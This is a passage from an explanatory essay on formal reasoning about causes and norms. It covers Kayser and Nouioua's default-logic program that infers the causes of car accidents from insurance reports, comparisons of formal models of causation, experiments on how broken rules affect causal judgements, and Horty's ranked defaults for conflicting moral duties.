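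This can put the blame on the wrong driver. Suppose an oncoming car suddenly swerves into the lane of a driver travelling at a normal speed. Both drivers must stop, but the innocent one is going too fast to do so. Backpropagation then gives the innocent driver an earlier duty to slow down, and since nothing prevented the driver from doing so, the program derives a primary anomaly. Kayser and Nouioua's parallel rule for events, such as something that makes a driver lose control, passes the duty back only if the event was predictable, but their rule for actions lacks that condition. In the 2006 program, Nouioua and Nicolas address the problem at an earlier step by cancelling the duty to stop when the obstacle was unpredictable.

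### From default rules to an answer set program

The researchers first worked out their derivations by hand. To automate them, they translated the rules into answer set programming, a form of logic programming. Nouioua's *Why did the accident happen?* gives the translation for each kind of rule. The examples below omit the declarations of vehicles and times, and ":-" means "if".

A strict rule becomes a pair. "A car that bumps into another has not stopped" is written:

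`-stopped(X,T) :- bumps(X,Y,T).`

`-bumps(X,Y,T) :- stopped(X,T).`

The second line is the contrapositive. It follows automatically in ordinary logic, but a logic program applies its rules only from right to left, so the programmer has to add it. A strict rule with several premises needs one contrapositive for each premise.

A normal default becomes a single rule. "A car under control stays under control" is written:

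`control(X,T+1) :- control(X,T), not -control(X,T+1).`

The minus sign means that a statement is false, while "not" means that the program has failed to derive the statement. The rule therefore applies unless the program can derive that the car is out of control.

A semi-normal default has a further "not" for the known exception. The lane rule is written:

`must_keep_lane(X,T) :- -stopped(X,T), not -must_keep_lane(X,T), not overtaking(X,T).`

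A solver finds an answer set the way one finds an extension, by checking a candidate set against the rules. It deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, and accepts the candidate if the remaining rules produce exactly what it contains. For an overtaking vehicle, the solver deletes the lane rule, so nothing produces the duty to keep the lane.

The translation loses some of the inferences that classical logic allows. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows both from "the light was red" and from "the light was not red" holds even if the colour of the light is unknown. The program cannot draw that conclusion, because it applies neither rule until it has derived one of the premises. Accident reports seldom call for this kind of reasoning, and giving it up allows existing software to process the rules. The team used the solver Smodels, with a companion program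 that replaces the variables in each rule with the vehicles and times in the report.

Finding the extensions of a default theory is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it for every theory. In *Raisonnement stratifié à base de normes pour inférer les causes*, Nouioua avoids the worst cases by arranging the rules in layers. The program first fills in the facts, then derives duties from them, then abilities, and finally anomalies. No property may depend on itself through a chain of rules, which excludes circles like the one among the three drivers at the junction.

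The layers also changed how duties arise. In the hedge derivation, the duty to slow down comes from the duty to stop. The layered program settles duties to drive slowly before duties to stop, so it cannot derive the first from the second. Instead, it probably derives the duty to slow down from a property called "cause of a later stop", which it settles among the facts.

### One loss of control and two consequences

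Nouioua and Nicolas show the program at work on the guardrail report, in which vehicle B loses control while overtaking the writer's vehicle A. The program tracks who has control in each state:

| State | Event | B in control | A in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting assumptions | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | B overtakes A | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | B loses control | No | Yes |
| 3 | B hits the central guardrail | No | Yes |
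| 4 | B cuts across A's path | No | Yes |
| 5 | A hits B | No | No |
| 6 | A hits the guardrail | No | No |

The writer never mentions losing control of A. The program infers it from a rule that a vehicle involved in two successive collisions was out of control after the first.

A driver who runs into another car has usually failed in a duty to stop. Here that duty does not arise in state 4, because B is out of control and therefore an unpredictable obstacle. A does fail in two other duties, but both failures are derived anomalies. In state 4, A must keep control, but the coming collision makes that impossible. In state 5, A must stop before the guardrail, but a driver without control has no available actions.

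In state 1, B also had a duty to keep control, and the program treats B as able to fulfil it. The loss of control in state 2 is therefore the primary anomaly. This judgement depends on the default that actions are available. If the writer had mentioned a patch of oil, the program could have classified the oil as a disruptive factor instead.

The printed derivation makes the guardrail an obstacle for B in state 1, but under the rule given for obstacles this should be state 2, one state before the impact. With the corrected date, B has a duty to stop in state 2 but cannot, which adds a third derived anomaly and leaves the primary one unchanged.

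### Sixty reports

The researchers tested the program on 60 reports from the French insurer MAIF. The reports range from 9 to 167 words, with an average of about 38, and 24 of them are a single sentence long. Together they contain 2,256 words, 500 of them distinct. Each report describes one to four agents and covers two to six time intervals.

According to Nouioua, the program used about 200 handwritten rules and found the expected primary and derived anomalies in all 60 reports, taking 6 to 30 seconds for each. Every report also produced exactly one answer set, or "stable model", which shows that the rules left no conflict unresolved in any of these texts. The layers alone do not guarantee a single answer set, because two opposed defaults about the same property produce two extensions even though they involve no circle.

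The perfect score is weak evidence of how the program would handle a new report, because the researchers wrote the rules after reading the reports and could keep adding or changing rules until every answer came out right. There are more than three rules for every report. Kayser and Nouioua made the same objection to an early version of the result, obtained by hand with around 100 rules, and called it "not meaningful yet". Running the rules on a computer removed the risk of mistakes in the derivations, but the program was still tested on the reports that had shaped the rules.

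The rule set also kept growing. Kayser and Nouioua had 74 rules for the first two layers of their original design. Nouioua later counted 150, and the total eventually reached 200. Some of this growth came from completing missing parts of the system, but the totals don't show how many new rules each additional report required, or whether that number was falling.

The team also made the test easier by selecting reports whose cause was clear to an ordinary reader and by having its own members decide what that reader would answer. A stronger test would use unseen reports and ask several people outside the project to name the cause of each accident. Their disagreements would also show how often a report has a single obvious cause.

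### From sentences to facts

The program started from logical facts that the researchers had prepared by hand, not from the reports themselves. Someone who knows the rules may unintentionally choose facts that make them work. For example, whether Mr L was driving "fairly slowly" is a judgement about the text, and the whole derivation depends on it.

Nouioua and Kayser tried to automate this step. In one example sentence, a driver reports having stopped at a red light and being struck from behind by vehicle B, whose driver had not managed to stop. Software labels each word with its part of speech, and a grammar of 340 rules extracts relations such as "subject of" and "object of". Further rules turn these relations into facts about vehicles. One replaces "the driver of B" with "B", since people often speak of a driver and a car as the same thing. The last stage orders the events, assigning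 the wait at the light to state 1 and the impact to state 2.

The grammar alone caused a good deal of trouble. Nouioua and Kayser expected drivers to use a fairly narrow range of constructions, and they admit they were wrong. The red-light sentence has 180 possible analyses, which yield 60 different sets of relations for later stages to sort out, and another sentence in the collection has 900 analyses. The researchers still had to work out by hand what words such as "his" and "it" referred to.

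They tried the grammar on 21 new reports containing 56 sentences. The average number of analyses per sentence rose only slightly, from 32.4 to 32.8. The grammar was therefore about as ambiguous on new text as before, but this does not show that the correct analysis was among those found. The trial also did not cover the causes of the accidents.

Nouioua and Kayser expected the system to perform worse on new reports, if only because of unfamiliar words and phrases, but could not estimate how much worse. They thought the grammar was fragile and the later stages fairly robust, but called the second belief a conjecture that still needed testing. These results come from a system that was unfinished in 2006. Kayser and Nouioua (2009) returned to the subject in *From the Description of an Accident to its Causes*, a forty-page article in *Artificial Intelligence*.

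### The writer's side of the story

Even a program that read every report perfectly could extract only what the writer chose to say. Estival and Gayral had already studied the factual and argumentative sides of such insurance reports in the 1990s, in *An NLP Approach to a Specific Type of Texts*.

Nouioua sets the argument aside and keeps the stated facts, while acknowledging that the argument also reveals norms. In the hedge report, for example, the last paragraph adds little to the sequence of events, but it explains why the writer did not see Mr L sooner, which an insurer might ask. A writer who offers this excuse accepts that drivers should look out for oncoming cars before they turn, so a program that discards the excuse loses this evidence for the norm.

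Keeping only the facts does not remove the bias, because the writer also selects and describes the facts. The case against Mr L depends on the statements that the writer was driving slowly and that Mr L was not. The writer had a strong motive to make both, and had only a moment to judge Mr L's speed after his car came into view. If Mr L had written the report and reversed the speeds, saying that he had stopped and the other car had not, the same derivation would have found that the other driver should have slowed down, because the rules treat both drivers alike.

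The program therefore finds the cause that a report suggests, which may not be the true cause. This matters little for Kayser and Nouioua's search for norms, since Mr L's version would blame a different person but rely on the same norm, that drivers should go slowly enough to stop. An insurer, however, has to decide who broke that norm, and the derivation helps most with this when both drivers have written a report. Running the program on each report would show that the dispute is about who was driving slowly, which the insurer could then check against the damage or a witness's account.

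## Braking on a wet road: whether the broken norm is the cause

Kayser and Nouioua's program searches for a broken norm because it treats a broken norm as the cause of an accident. Other researchers define causes differently. Kayser and Nouioua joined a larger French group that applied six formal models of causation to the same accident report. *Causalité*, the project slides by Benferhat, Bonnefon and colleagues, sets out the six results, and *A Comparative Study of Six Formal Models of Causal Ascription* (2008) is the group's published comparison.

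In the report, the car in front brakes and surprises the driver behind, who cannot change lane and, on a wet road, fails to stop in time. Call the writer A and the driver in front B. All six models use the same variables:

- B brakes in front of A.
- A is surprised.
- A has no option of changing lane.
- A brakes in response, either promptly or late.
- The road is wet.
- An accident happens.

They also share some background knowledge. Accidents and surprise are abnormal. A late reaction on a wet road promotes an accident. If B brakes and A cannot change lane, surprise promotes a late reaction, and its absence promotes a prompt one. Each model interprets "abnormal" and "promotes" in its own way, and the answers differ:

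| Model | Main cause | Test for a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Structural equations | Every factor | Does the accident depend on this factor? |
| Non-monotonic logic | Late reaction and wet road | Does this factor make an unexpected accident expected? |
| Trajectories | Surprise | Would events normally have ended safely without this factor? |
| Norms | Not reducing speed in time | Did an agent neglect a duty that the agent could have fulfilled? |
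| Causal graphs | Late reaction and wet road | Does forcing this factor to occur make an accident the more plausible outcome? |
| Explanatory coherence | Wet road and surprise (and late reaction) | How well does this factor fit with everything else that is accepted? |

### Where the answers come from

A structural equation states how the value of one variable depends on others. Here the accident happens if and only if the road is wet and A reacts late. The late reaction depends on B's braking, the blocked lane and A's surprise. Changing any of these five factors prevents the accident, so all five are causes. Benferhat and colleagues consider this lack of selectivity a weakness, although a road engineer looking for ways to prevent such accidents might want the whole list. They also point out that the model needs complete information, which is not always available.

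The non-monotonic model starts from what people expect. Write K |~ B for "given K, one normally expects B". Then A causes B in context K if

K |~ ¬B and K ∧ A |~ B

A "facilitates" B if learning A removes the expectation of ¬B without creating an expectation of B. One normally expects no accident, but one does expect an accident after a late reaction on a wet road, so the late reaction and the wet road together are the cause. *Background default knowledge and causality ascriptions* (Bonnefon, Da Silva Neves and colleagues, 2006) reported experimental data supporting the basic definitions.

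The result depends on the choice of context, which is empty in this derivation. If the context instead included B's braking, the blocked lane and the wet road, we would still expect A to be alert, brake promptly and avoid an accident. Once we add that A was surprised, the same rules lead us to expect a late reaction and an accident. A's surprise alone then meets the definition of a cause.

In Florence Dupin de Saint-Cyr's trajectory model, the cause is also A's surprise. A trajectory is a sequence of states of the world. The model first finds the least surprising trajectories that fit the report, leaving out, for example, one in which the road is dry, then wet, then dry again. It then changes a single fact, such as A's surprise, and finds the trajectories closest to the originals in which the change holds. Without the surprise, no accident normally follows. Testing the other factors the same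 way can produce more causes, and Dupin de Saint-Cyr suggests narrowing them down according to why someone is asking. A person who wants to assign responsibility, for instance, should look for something an agent did.

The graphical model represents causal links as arrows and is used to work out what happens when someone sets a variable to a certain value. This separates causes from mere correlations. Yellow teeth are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both, but painting someone's teeth yellow would not cause cancer. The version used here ranks outcomes by plausibility. For yes-or-no variables, this ranking can represent the expectations in the non-monotonic model, so it is unsurprising that the two models agree.

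The coherence model, based on the philosopher Paul Thagard's work, is a network in which explanations strengthen one another and incompatible claims weaken one another. Activation spreads through the network until it settles, and a factor's final activation measures its causal power. The network gives priority to the conditions at the start of the accident, which may be why it rates the late reaction as a less certain cause than the wet road.

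Kayser and Nouioua's model adds a norm that drivers must reduce speed on a wet road. Driver A also had a duty to stop, because A had to avoid B's car and could not change lane. By then A was unable to stop, so the failure to stop is only a derived anomaly. The primary anomaly is that A had not slowed down earlier.

Speed is not among the shared variables, and the driver does not mention it. The model therefore needs the extra premise that A had not slowed down, presumably inferred from A's failure to stop. But a driver who had slowed down and then met unusually hard braking could have written the same report. The driver offers the wet road as an excuse, but under the added norm it is the reason the driver should have been going more slowly.

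Benferhat and colleagues describe the agreement among the models as poor. They acknowledge that some models use knowledge that others lack, so the differences do not come from the definitions of "cause" alone. If the structural equations included A's speed, driving too fast would also be a cause. The norm-based model differs in favouring causes that agents control, so it never selects the wet road as the cause.

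### Grading causes by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, combine structural equations with a ranking of what is normal. They start from the definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl that makes every factor in the wet-road report a cause. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a way to divide the variables into those on the causal path from X to the outcome and those off it, and to choose values for the off-path variables, such that:
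   - changing X while the off-path variables have the chosen values prevents the outcome;
   - leaving X unchanged preserves the outcome, even if only some of the off-path variables take the chosen values and some of the path variables are held at their actual values.
3. The event has no superfluous parts. "Dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of a fire if dropping the match is enough.

The second condition deals with cases where a simple "but for" test fails. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started a fire. Without the lightning, the match would still have started one. But if we suppose the arsonist dropped no match, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, the match is also a cause.

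Halpern and Hitchcock call the imagined world in which the outcome does not happen a "witness" for the cause. They also require the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world. They then grade causes by their most normal witnesses, so the "best" cause is the one whose removal gives the most normal world.

Their example is a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot weather. A neighbour does not water the homeowner's flowers, and the flowers die. Let H = 1 if the weather is hot, W = 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D = 1 if they die. The equation is:

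D = H × (1 − W)

With worlds written as (H, W, D), the actual world is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the hot weather is (0, 0, 0), where the weather is cool and the flowers survive without water. The witness for the neighbour's omission is (1, 1, 0), where the neighbour waters them. Someone who thinks that doing nothing is always more normal than acting might rank the worlds like this, from most to least normal:

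(0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0)

The weather is a cause because its witness is more normal than the actual world, but the neighbour's omission is not, because its witness is less normal. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, (1, 1, 0) could rank at least as high as the actual world, and the omission would become a cause. The equation is the same in both cases, so two people can agree on how the flowers died but disagree about the cause.

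One objection is that causation should not depend on anyone's norms. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the equations describe an objective structure, but judgements about what caused a particular event serve other purposes, such as assigning responsibility, and norms are relevant to those purposes. They add that people can argue rationally about a ranking. For example, a lawyer who says that a defendant caused some harm would have to defend the assumptions about what was normal.

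In the wet-road case, if we rank surprise as abnormal and rain and braking as ordinary, A's surprise is a better cause than the wet surface. If we add A's speed and the duty to slow down, A's speed is also a strong candidate. In one witness world A is alert but still driving too fast, and in the other A is surprised but has slowed down. Each world is more normal than the other in one respect, and Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines treat such worlds as incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. The broken norm becomes the best cause only if we decide that breaching a duty is more abnormal than being surprised.

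The approach also requires us to identify a breach before we decide what caused the harm. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that we cannot do this for a norm such as "don't cause problems". The same is true of the earlier norm that harming a person must be avoided, since we cannot tell who broke it until we know who caused the harm.

### Whether people name the rule-breaker

In a story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008), Professor Smith and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk. Assistants may take pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Each participant rated one of two statements, that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). Halpern and Hitchcock report an average of 2.2 for the professor and −1.2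 for the assistant. Professors in the story regularly take pens, so Smith's act was forbidden but not unusual.

When Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment in 2010, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each person was the cause. The average rating was 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The difference was statistically significant, but participants on average barely agreed that the professor was the cause. In another version, where professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done the same thing in both versions. Halpern and Hitchcock take such shifts as evidence that people judge causes by comparing them, as their own grading of causes predicts.

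Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, tested a story that resembles the child in the road. Mark is rollerblading on a path behind Lauren, who is on foot. A cat jumps out, Lauren steps aside to avoid it, and Mark runs into her. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions and analysed 220 responses. One version mentioned no rule, and in each of the others Mark broke a different one:

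- Rollerblading on the path is forbidden.
- Rollerbladers may use the path only if they wear a helmet.
- Rollerbladers may use the path only if they wear a grey T-shirt.

Participants rated their agreement with "Mark caused the accident" from 1 to 7. Compared with the version without a rule, the ban raised agreement by 1.50 standard deviations, a large effect. The helmet rule raised it by 0.65 and the T-shirt rule by 0.78, although a helmet would have protected only Mark and the colour of a T-shirt does not affect whether a collision happens.

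The last two results are less absurd than they look, because the story says that Mark was not allowed on the path without a helmet or a grey T-shirt. He could have obeyed either rule by staying away, and then he would not have hit Lauren. Participants may have been responding to his being on the path when he wasn't allowed there, rather than to what he was wearing.

### Rules unrelated to the harm

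The stories in Güver and Kneer (2025), *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, are less open to this explanation. The paper reports five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants. In one story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, fires coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured. Depending on the version, Mark breaks no rule, violates a ban on smoking, violates a ban on going topless, or ignores a request that everyone wear a green cap to help set a world record, though a cap would not have stopped the fire.

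In another story, sparks from construction work set fire to rubbish bags that Mark has left outside his building. Depending on the version, the rule forbids leaving objects near the entrance, requires blue bags instead of grey ones, or requires a special sailor's knot.

Some participants read only one version. Others read the version without a rule next to one in which a rule was broken, and rated both. The table gives the change in agreement that Mark caused the injuries, compared with the version without a rule, in standard deviations. A minus sign marks a decrease:

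| Rule that Mark breaks | Festival, read alone | Festival, side by side | Rubbish, read alone | Rubbish, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the harm | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Sensible but unrelated | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Participants who read a single version rated Mark as more of a cause when he had broken a rule, even a silly one. When participants could compare versions, the silly rule's effect was not statistically significant in either story, and about four in five gave Mark the same causal rating in both versions. Güver and Kneer conclude that most people, on reflection, do not think a silly rule matters. The layout may also have encouraged consistent answers, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because relevant rules still had a substantial effect.

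To test whether participants thought a rule-breaker should have foreseen the danger, Güver and Kneer asked some of them how foreseeable an accident was before telling them that one had happened. Breaking a silly or unrelated rule made no significant difference to these answers, yet the same participants later rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause. Participants who already knew the outcome did consider the accident more foreseeable when Mark had broken such a rule, which Güver and Kneer attribute to hindsight.

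All the participants in the 2025 experiments were American, and the paper uses only three stories, but the effect of relevant rules has wider support. *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge in children's and adults' causal selection* (2016) found that five-year-olds also tend to pick the rule-breaker as the cause.

### What the explanations mean for a program

On the counterfactual explanation, a broken rule makes people imagine what would have happened if the agent had obeyed it. Smith's breach stands out as a cause because the receptionist would have had a pen if Smith had followed the policy. This explanation supports looking for broken norms, but it also requires checking that obeying the norm would have prevented the accident. Benferhat and colleagues include a similar condition in their informal description of the norm-based model, which says that the accident must be a normal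 consequence of the wrong behaviour. The formal rule for a primary anomaly omits this condition and checks only duty and ability. If the program contained the T-shirt rule, it would count Mark's blue T-shirt as a primary anomaly in any collision.

A "but for" check would rule out the green cap and the sailor's knot, but it would not be enough for traffic. Güver and Kneer cite an American case from 1899, *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough*, in which a tree fell on a speeding tram. The accident depended on the breach, because at a lower speed the tram would not have been under the tree when it fell. The court still held that the speeding was not the cause, since going fast does not generally make trees more likely to fall on trams. To reach the same answer, a program would also need information about which dangers a speed limit is meant to reduce.

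The counterfactual explanation does not easily fit the experiments on silly rules, because wearing the green cap would have changed nothing. Its defenders could reply that participants wrongly believed the cap would have made a difference, and Güver and Kneer did not ask them whether they believed this.

Another explanation is that the question "Did Mark cause the accident?" is ambiguous. It can mean "Did Mark's action help produce the collision?" or "Should Mark answer for it?" Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, compare this explanation with the counterfactual account and with the theory that blame distorts causal judgement, and they favour the ambiguity explanation. If blame made people exaggerate an agent's causal influence, they should also give higher estimates of how strongly the agent's action affects the outcome. The counterfactual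 account predicts that norms affect only which cause people select, not how they think causes and effects are linked.

In an earlier study, *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions in Contexts of Norm Violations*, participants learned about the causal links trial by trial, and norms no longer affected their causal judgements. Danks and colleagues also found kinds of causal reasoning that moral considerations did not influence. The ambiguity explains less well why many people rated Mark differently when they saw the version with the smoking ban and the version without a rule on the same page, because they would have had to interpret the same question in two ways at once.

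If the question is ambiguous, a program that equates causes with broken norms answers the question about accountability. An insurer may want that, but an engineer studying skids would need a different program. Accountability also depends on what people know. Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips found that people do not treat someone who breaks a rule unknowingly as more of a cause than someone who obeys it. To match this judgement, a program would have to record whether a driver could see the speed sign. Sytsma goes further than Samland and Waldmann, arguing that responsibility is part of the ordinary meaning of "cause". On that view, the program's answer needs no special label, but silly rules should have no effect because they do not make anyone more responsible.

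Güver and Kneer think that bias best explains the results for silly and unrelated rules. In their account, people dislike the rule-breaker, want to blame him, and exaggerate his causal role to justify the blame. In the festival and rubbish experiments, the effect of a broken rule on causal ratings was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for blame. This fits the theory but does not show which judgement came first, since people may also blame Mark because they think he caused the harm. Bias also does not easily explain why relevant rules kept much of their effect when participants could compare the versions. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases persist even after people notice them, but leave open whether this effect is a bias.

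Kayser and Nouioua tested their norm-based program against the answers they expected from an ordinary reader. If readers are biased and exaggerate the causal role of rule-breakers, the program can match their answers and still be wrong about what caused the accident. This bias would do little harm to the plan to collect norms, because people who blame Mark for his T-shirt still reveal that they know the rule. But an insurer who relied on the same answer could hold a driver liable for a breach that made no difference to the crash.

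## A lunch promise and a drowning child: norms in conflict

Kayser and Nouioua put the swerving driver's duty not to harm people above the duty to keep control, but nothing in their formal language expresses that ranking. Philosophers usually discuss such rankings using a simpler case. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you pass a child drowning in a pond. If you stop to help, you will miss the lunch. Nearly everyone agrees you should save the child, but it is less clear what happens to the promise.

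In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross answered that the promise gives you a prima facie duty to be at the lunch, meaning that going would be your duty if nothing else of moral importance counted against it. Ross listed several such duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, helping others and not harming them. Your actual duty depends on which of these is weightiest in the circumstances.

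Ross's prima facie duty is a real duty, though the Latin suggests one that only seems to exist. The emergency does not cancel your promise, which still counts in favour of lunch while you wade into the pond. That is why you owe your friend an explanation afterwards, and perhaps another lunch.

Ross gave no general ranking of these duties. Keeping a promise to deliver someone's insulin matters more than helping a stranger with a suitcase, but helping a drowning child matters more than keeping a lunch promise. Ross's view is plausible, but it doesn't explain how a reasoner gets from several duties to one conclusion.

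### Horty's ranked defaults

The philosopher John Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, treats each such duty as a default rule with a rank. Horty writes a default as X → Y, where X is the premise and Y the conclusion, and it works much like one of Reiter's normal defaults. A fixed priority default theory ⟨W, D, <⟩ consists of a set of facts W, a set of defaults D, and an ordering <, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ is the stronger default. For the lunch case:

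- W contains *promise*, *drowning* and ¬(*lunch* ∧ *rescue*).
- δ1 is *promise* → *lunch*.
- δ2 is *drowning* → *rescue*.
- δ1 < δ2.

The ranking belongs to this case only. With the insulin and the suitcase it would run the other way.

A scenario S is any subset of the defaults, and Conc(S) is the set of conclusions of the defaults in S. Horty defines four sets to find the scenario a reasoner should accept. The sign ⊢ means "entails".

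- Triggered(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}. The premise of δ is established.
- Conflicted(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}. The scenario already rules out the conclusion of δ.
- Defeated(S) = {δ ∈ D : some δ′ ∈ Triggered(S) has δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}. A stronger triggered default supports a contrary conclusion.
- Binding(S) contains the defaults that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

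A scenario is stable if S = Binding(S), so that it contains all the defaults that are binding in it and no others. With two defaults there are four scenarios to check:

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | δ1, δ2 | none | δ1 | δ2 | No |
| {δ1} | δ1, δ2 | δ2 | δ1 | none | No |
| {δ2} | δ1, δ2 | δ1 | δ1 | δ2 | Yes |
| {δ1, δ2} | δ1, δ2 | δ1, δ2 | δ1 | none | No |

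Only {δ2} is stable. Its extension consists of the facts, *rescue*, and everything that follows from them, including ¬*lunch*. So you ought to save the child and miss the lunch.

The definition of defeat above follows *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) in including the background facts W in the test, and the result depends on this. Horty's slides leave W out, so the stronger conclusion must contradict the weaker one by itself. *Rescue* doesn't contradict *lunch* by itself, since on another day you might manage both. δ1 would then not be defeated, {δ1} would be stable as well, and you could go to lunch.

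For Horty, a reason is the premise of a triggered default. In the stable scenario, δ1 is still triggered, so your promise is still a reason to be at lunch, though a defeated one. This is close to Ross's view that the duty survives and explains the apology.

A scenario can be stable and still be unacceptable. If the only default is A → A and there are no facts, the scenario containing it is stable, because the conclusion supplies its own premise. Horty therefore also requires that the reasoner be able to reach every premise from the facts, and calls a scenario "proper" if it passes both tests. Some theories have no proper scenario, just as the rules for the three drivers at the junction had no extension.

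### Two promises of equal weight

In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) describe a conflict in which neither norm ranks above the other. You have promised to have a private dinner tonight with each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed if you cancelled. Let δ1 be the default for the first twin and δ2 the default for the second. Neither defeats the other, so {δ1} and {δ2} are both stable, and there are two extensions, as in the example of Nixon, who is both a Quaker and a Republican.

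What you ought to do now depends on how the extensions determine an "ought". In the book *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty develops a deontic logic for each of two answers:

- On the conflict account, you ought to do A if at least one extension contains A. You ought to dine with the first twin, and you ought to dine with the second. It doesn't follow that you ought to do both, because no extension contains both dinners.
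- On the disjunctive account, you ought to do A only if every extension contains A. You ought to dine with one twin or the other, but there is neither twin with whom you ought to dine.

The conflict account goes back to Bas van Fraassen. In 1973 he argued that standard deontic logic was wrong to rule out irresolvable moral conflicts, and he sketched an alternative, which Horty later reconstructed with default logic. In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) defends the disjunctive view, on which the only obligation in an insoluble conflict is to satisfy one of the two prima facie obligations. Both accounts give the same result for the drowning child, because that case has a single extension.

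Both have to allow some duties to combine. Nair's *Conflicting Reasons, Unconflicting 'Ought's* gives an example that it traces to van Fraassen. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform public service, and his religion forbids him to fight. Together, the two rules imply that Smith ought to perform public service, although neither requires it alone.

Two simple principles would explain this. If you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it involves, and if you ought to do each of two compatible things, you ought to do both. But suppose you have promised Sam to meet for a drink and promised Melissa that you won't. By the first principle, you ought to meet Sam or throw Sam into a canal. That is compatible with not meeting Sam, so by the second principle you ought to do both. The only way to do both is to throw Sam into a canal, so you ought to do that. Standard deontic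 logic derives similarly absurd duties from conflicting promises, and limiting the second principle to compatible duties does not prevent them.

Horty's theory doesn't produce the canal conclusion because it combines conclusions only within a single extension. Smith's two duties are compatible, so they belong to the same extension, which also contains the conclusion about public service. The promises to Sam and Melissa are in different extensions, so the theory doesn't combine them, and neither extension contains the canal conclusion.

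One argument for the conflict account is that you made each twin a complete promise, and the one you leave out can complain that you ought to have come. But a defeated reason can explain this complaint, as it explained the apology after the rescue, without a second all-things-considered duty. A supporter of the disjunctive account can add that, on the conflict account, you fail to do something you ought to do whichever promise you keep.

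The disjunctive account has trouble explaining where the duty to have dinner with one twin or the other comes from, since you never promised anyone that. According to Nair, almost all philosophers who think that reasons explain what we ought to do assume that every "ought" rests on a reason for that very act. Nair rejects this assumption and distinguishes between reasons that derive from other reasons and reasons that do not. Thomason (2012), in a review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults*, thinks Horty shows that both accounts are viable, but doubts that either suits someone making plans. You need a specific plan for the evening, and what all the possible plans have in common may not be one.

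Reasons can also be unranked without being equally strong. Nair and Horty recall Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home to care for his mother, and whose reasons seem to have no common measure. A small extra consideration, such as one twin having already started cooking, would settle the twins' case but would hardly settle the student's. The formal ordering represents both cases the same way, with neither default above the other.

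### Reasoning about the ranking

A ranking can come from authority, as when a national law overrides a provincial one, or from the reliability of a source, or from specificity. People also argue about rankings. Suppose the twins' situations differ after all, because you promised the first twin earlier but the second has travelled further. Horty lets defaults have rankings as their conclusions:

- δ3 is *promised-first-twin-earlier* → δ2 < δ1.
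- δ4 is *second-twin-travelled-further* → δ1 < δ2.
- δ5 is *custom-favours-earlier-promises* → δ4 < δ3.

The ranking that helps to select a scenario comes from the scenario itself, which looks circular. Horty handles this by guessing and checking. The reasoner picks a scenario, reads off the ranking it implies, and tests whether the scenario is proper under that ranking. The scenario {δ1, δ3, δ5} passes, but {δ2, δ4, δ5} fails because δ5 ranks δ3 above δ4, so δ3 defeats δ4. You therefore ought to dine with the first twin.

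Ranking reasons still does not allow them to be added together. In Nair and Horty's example, Max would skip an inconvenient wedding if only Aunt Olive or only Aunt Petunia were going, but the chance to see both makes the trip worthwhile. The inconvenience outranks each reason to go taken separately, so under Horty's definitions Max should stay at home. One could add a stronger default for seeing both aunts, but that would not explain how it relates to the defaults for seeing each one.

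Adding up the weights of reasons would not always work either. Two symptoms might each be a reason to give a drug, because each suggests a disease that the drug treats. But together they might suggest a third disease that the drug does not treat. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of when and how reasons combine.

### Disqualified reasons

Suppose your friend had extracted the lunch promise by threatening you. In *Moral Principles*, Knoks uses a case like this to distinguish a promise that is outweighed from one that never gave you a reason to keep it. If the threat were just a stronger reason against going, you would still have some reason to go. Most people think you have none and owe no apology for staying away.

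Epistemologists call this undercutting and distinguish it from rebutting, in which a stronger reason supports the opposite conclusion. In practical reasoning, the philosopher Joseph Raz called a reason that works this way an exclusionary reason. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school is good, but Colin worries that using it would undermine his support for public education. He has also promised his wife to consider only their son's interests in such decisions. The promise removes the worry about public education from his deliberation without favouring either choice of school.

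Horty represents exclusion with a predicate, Out(δ), and changes one definition, so that a default counts as triggered only if the scenario does not imply that it is out. With some names changed, Colin's defaults are:

- δ1 is *good-education* → *private-school*.
- δ2 is *undermines-public-education* → ¬*private-school*.
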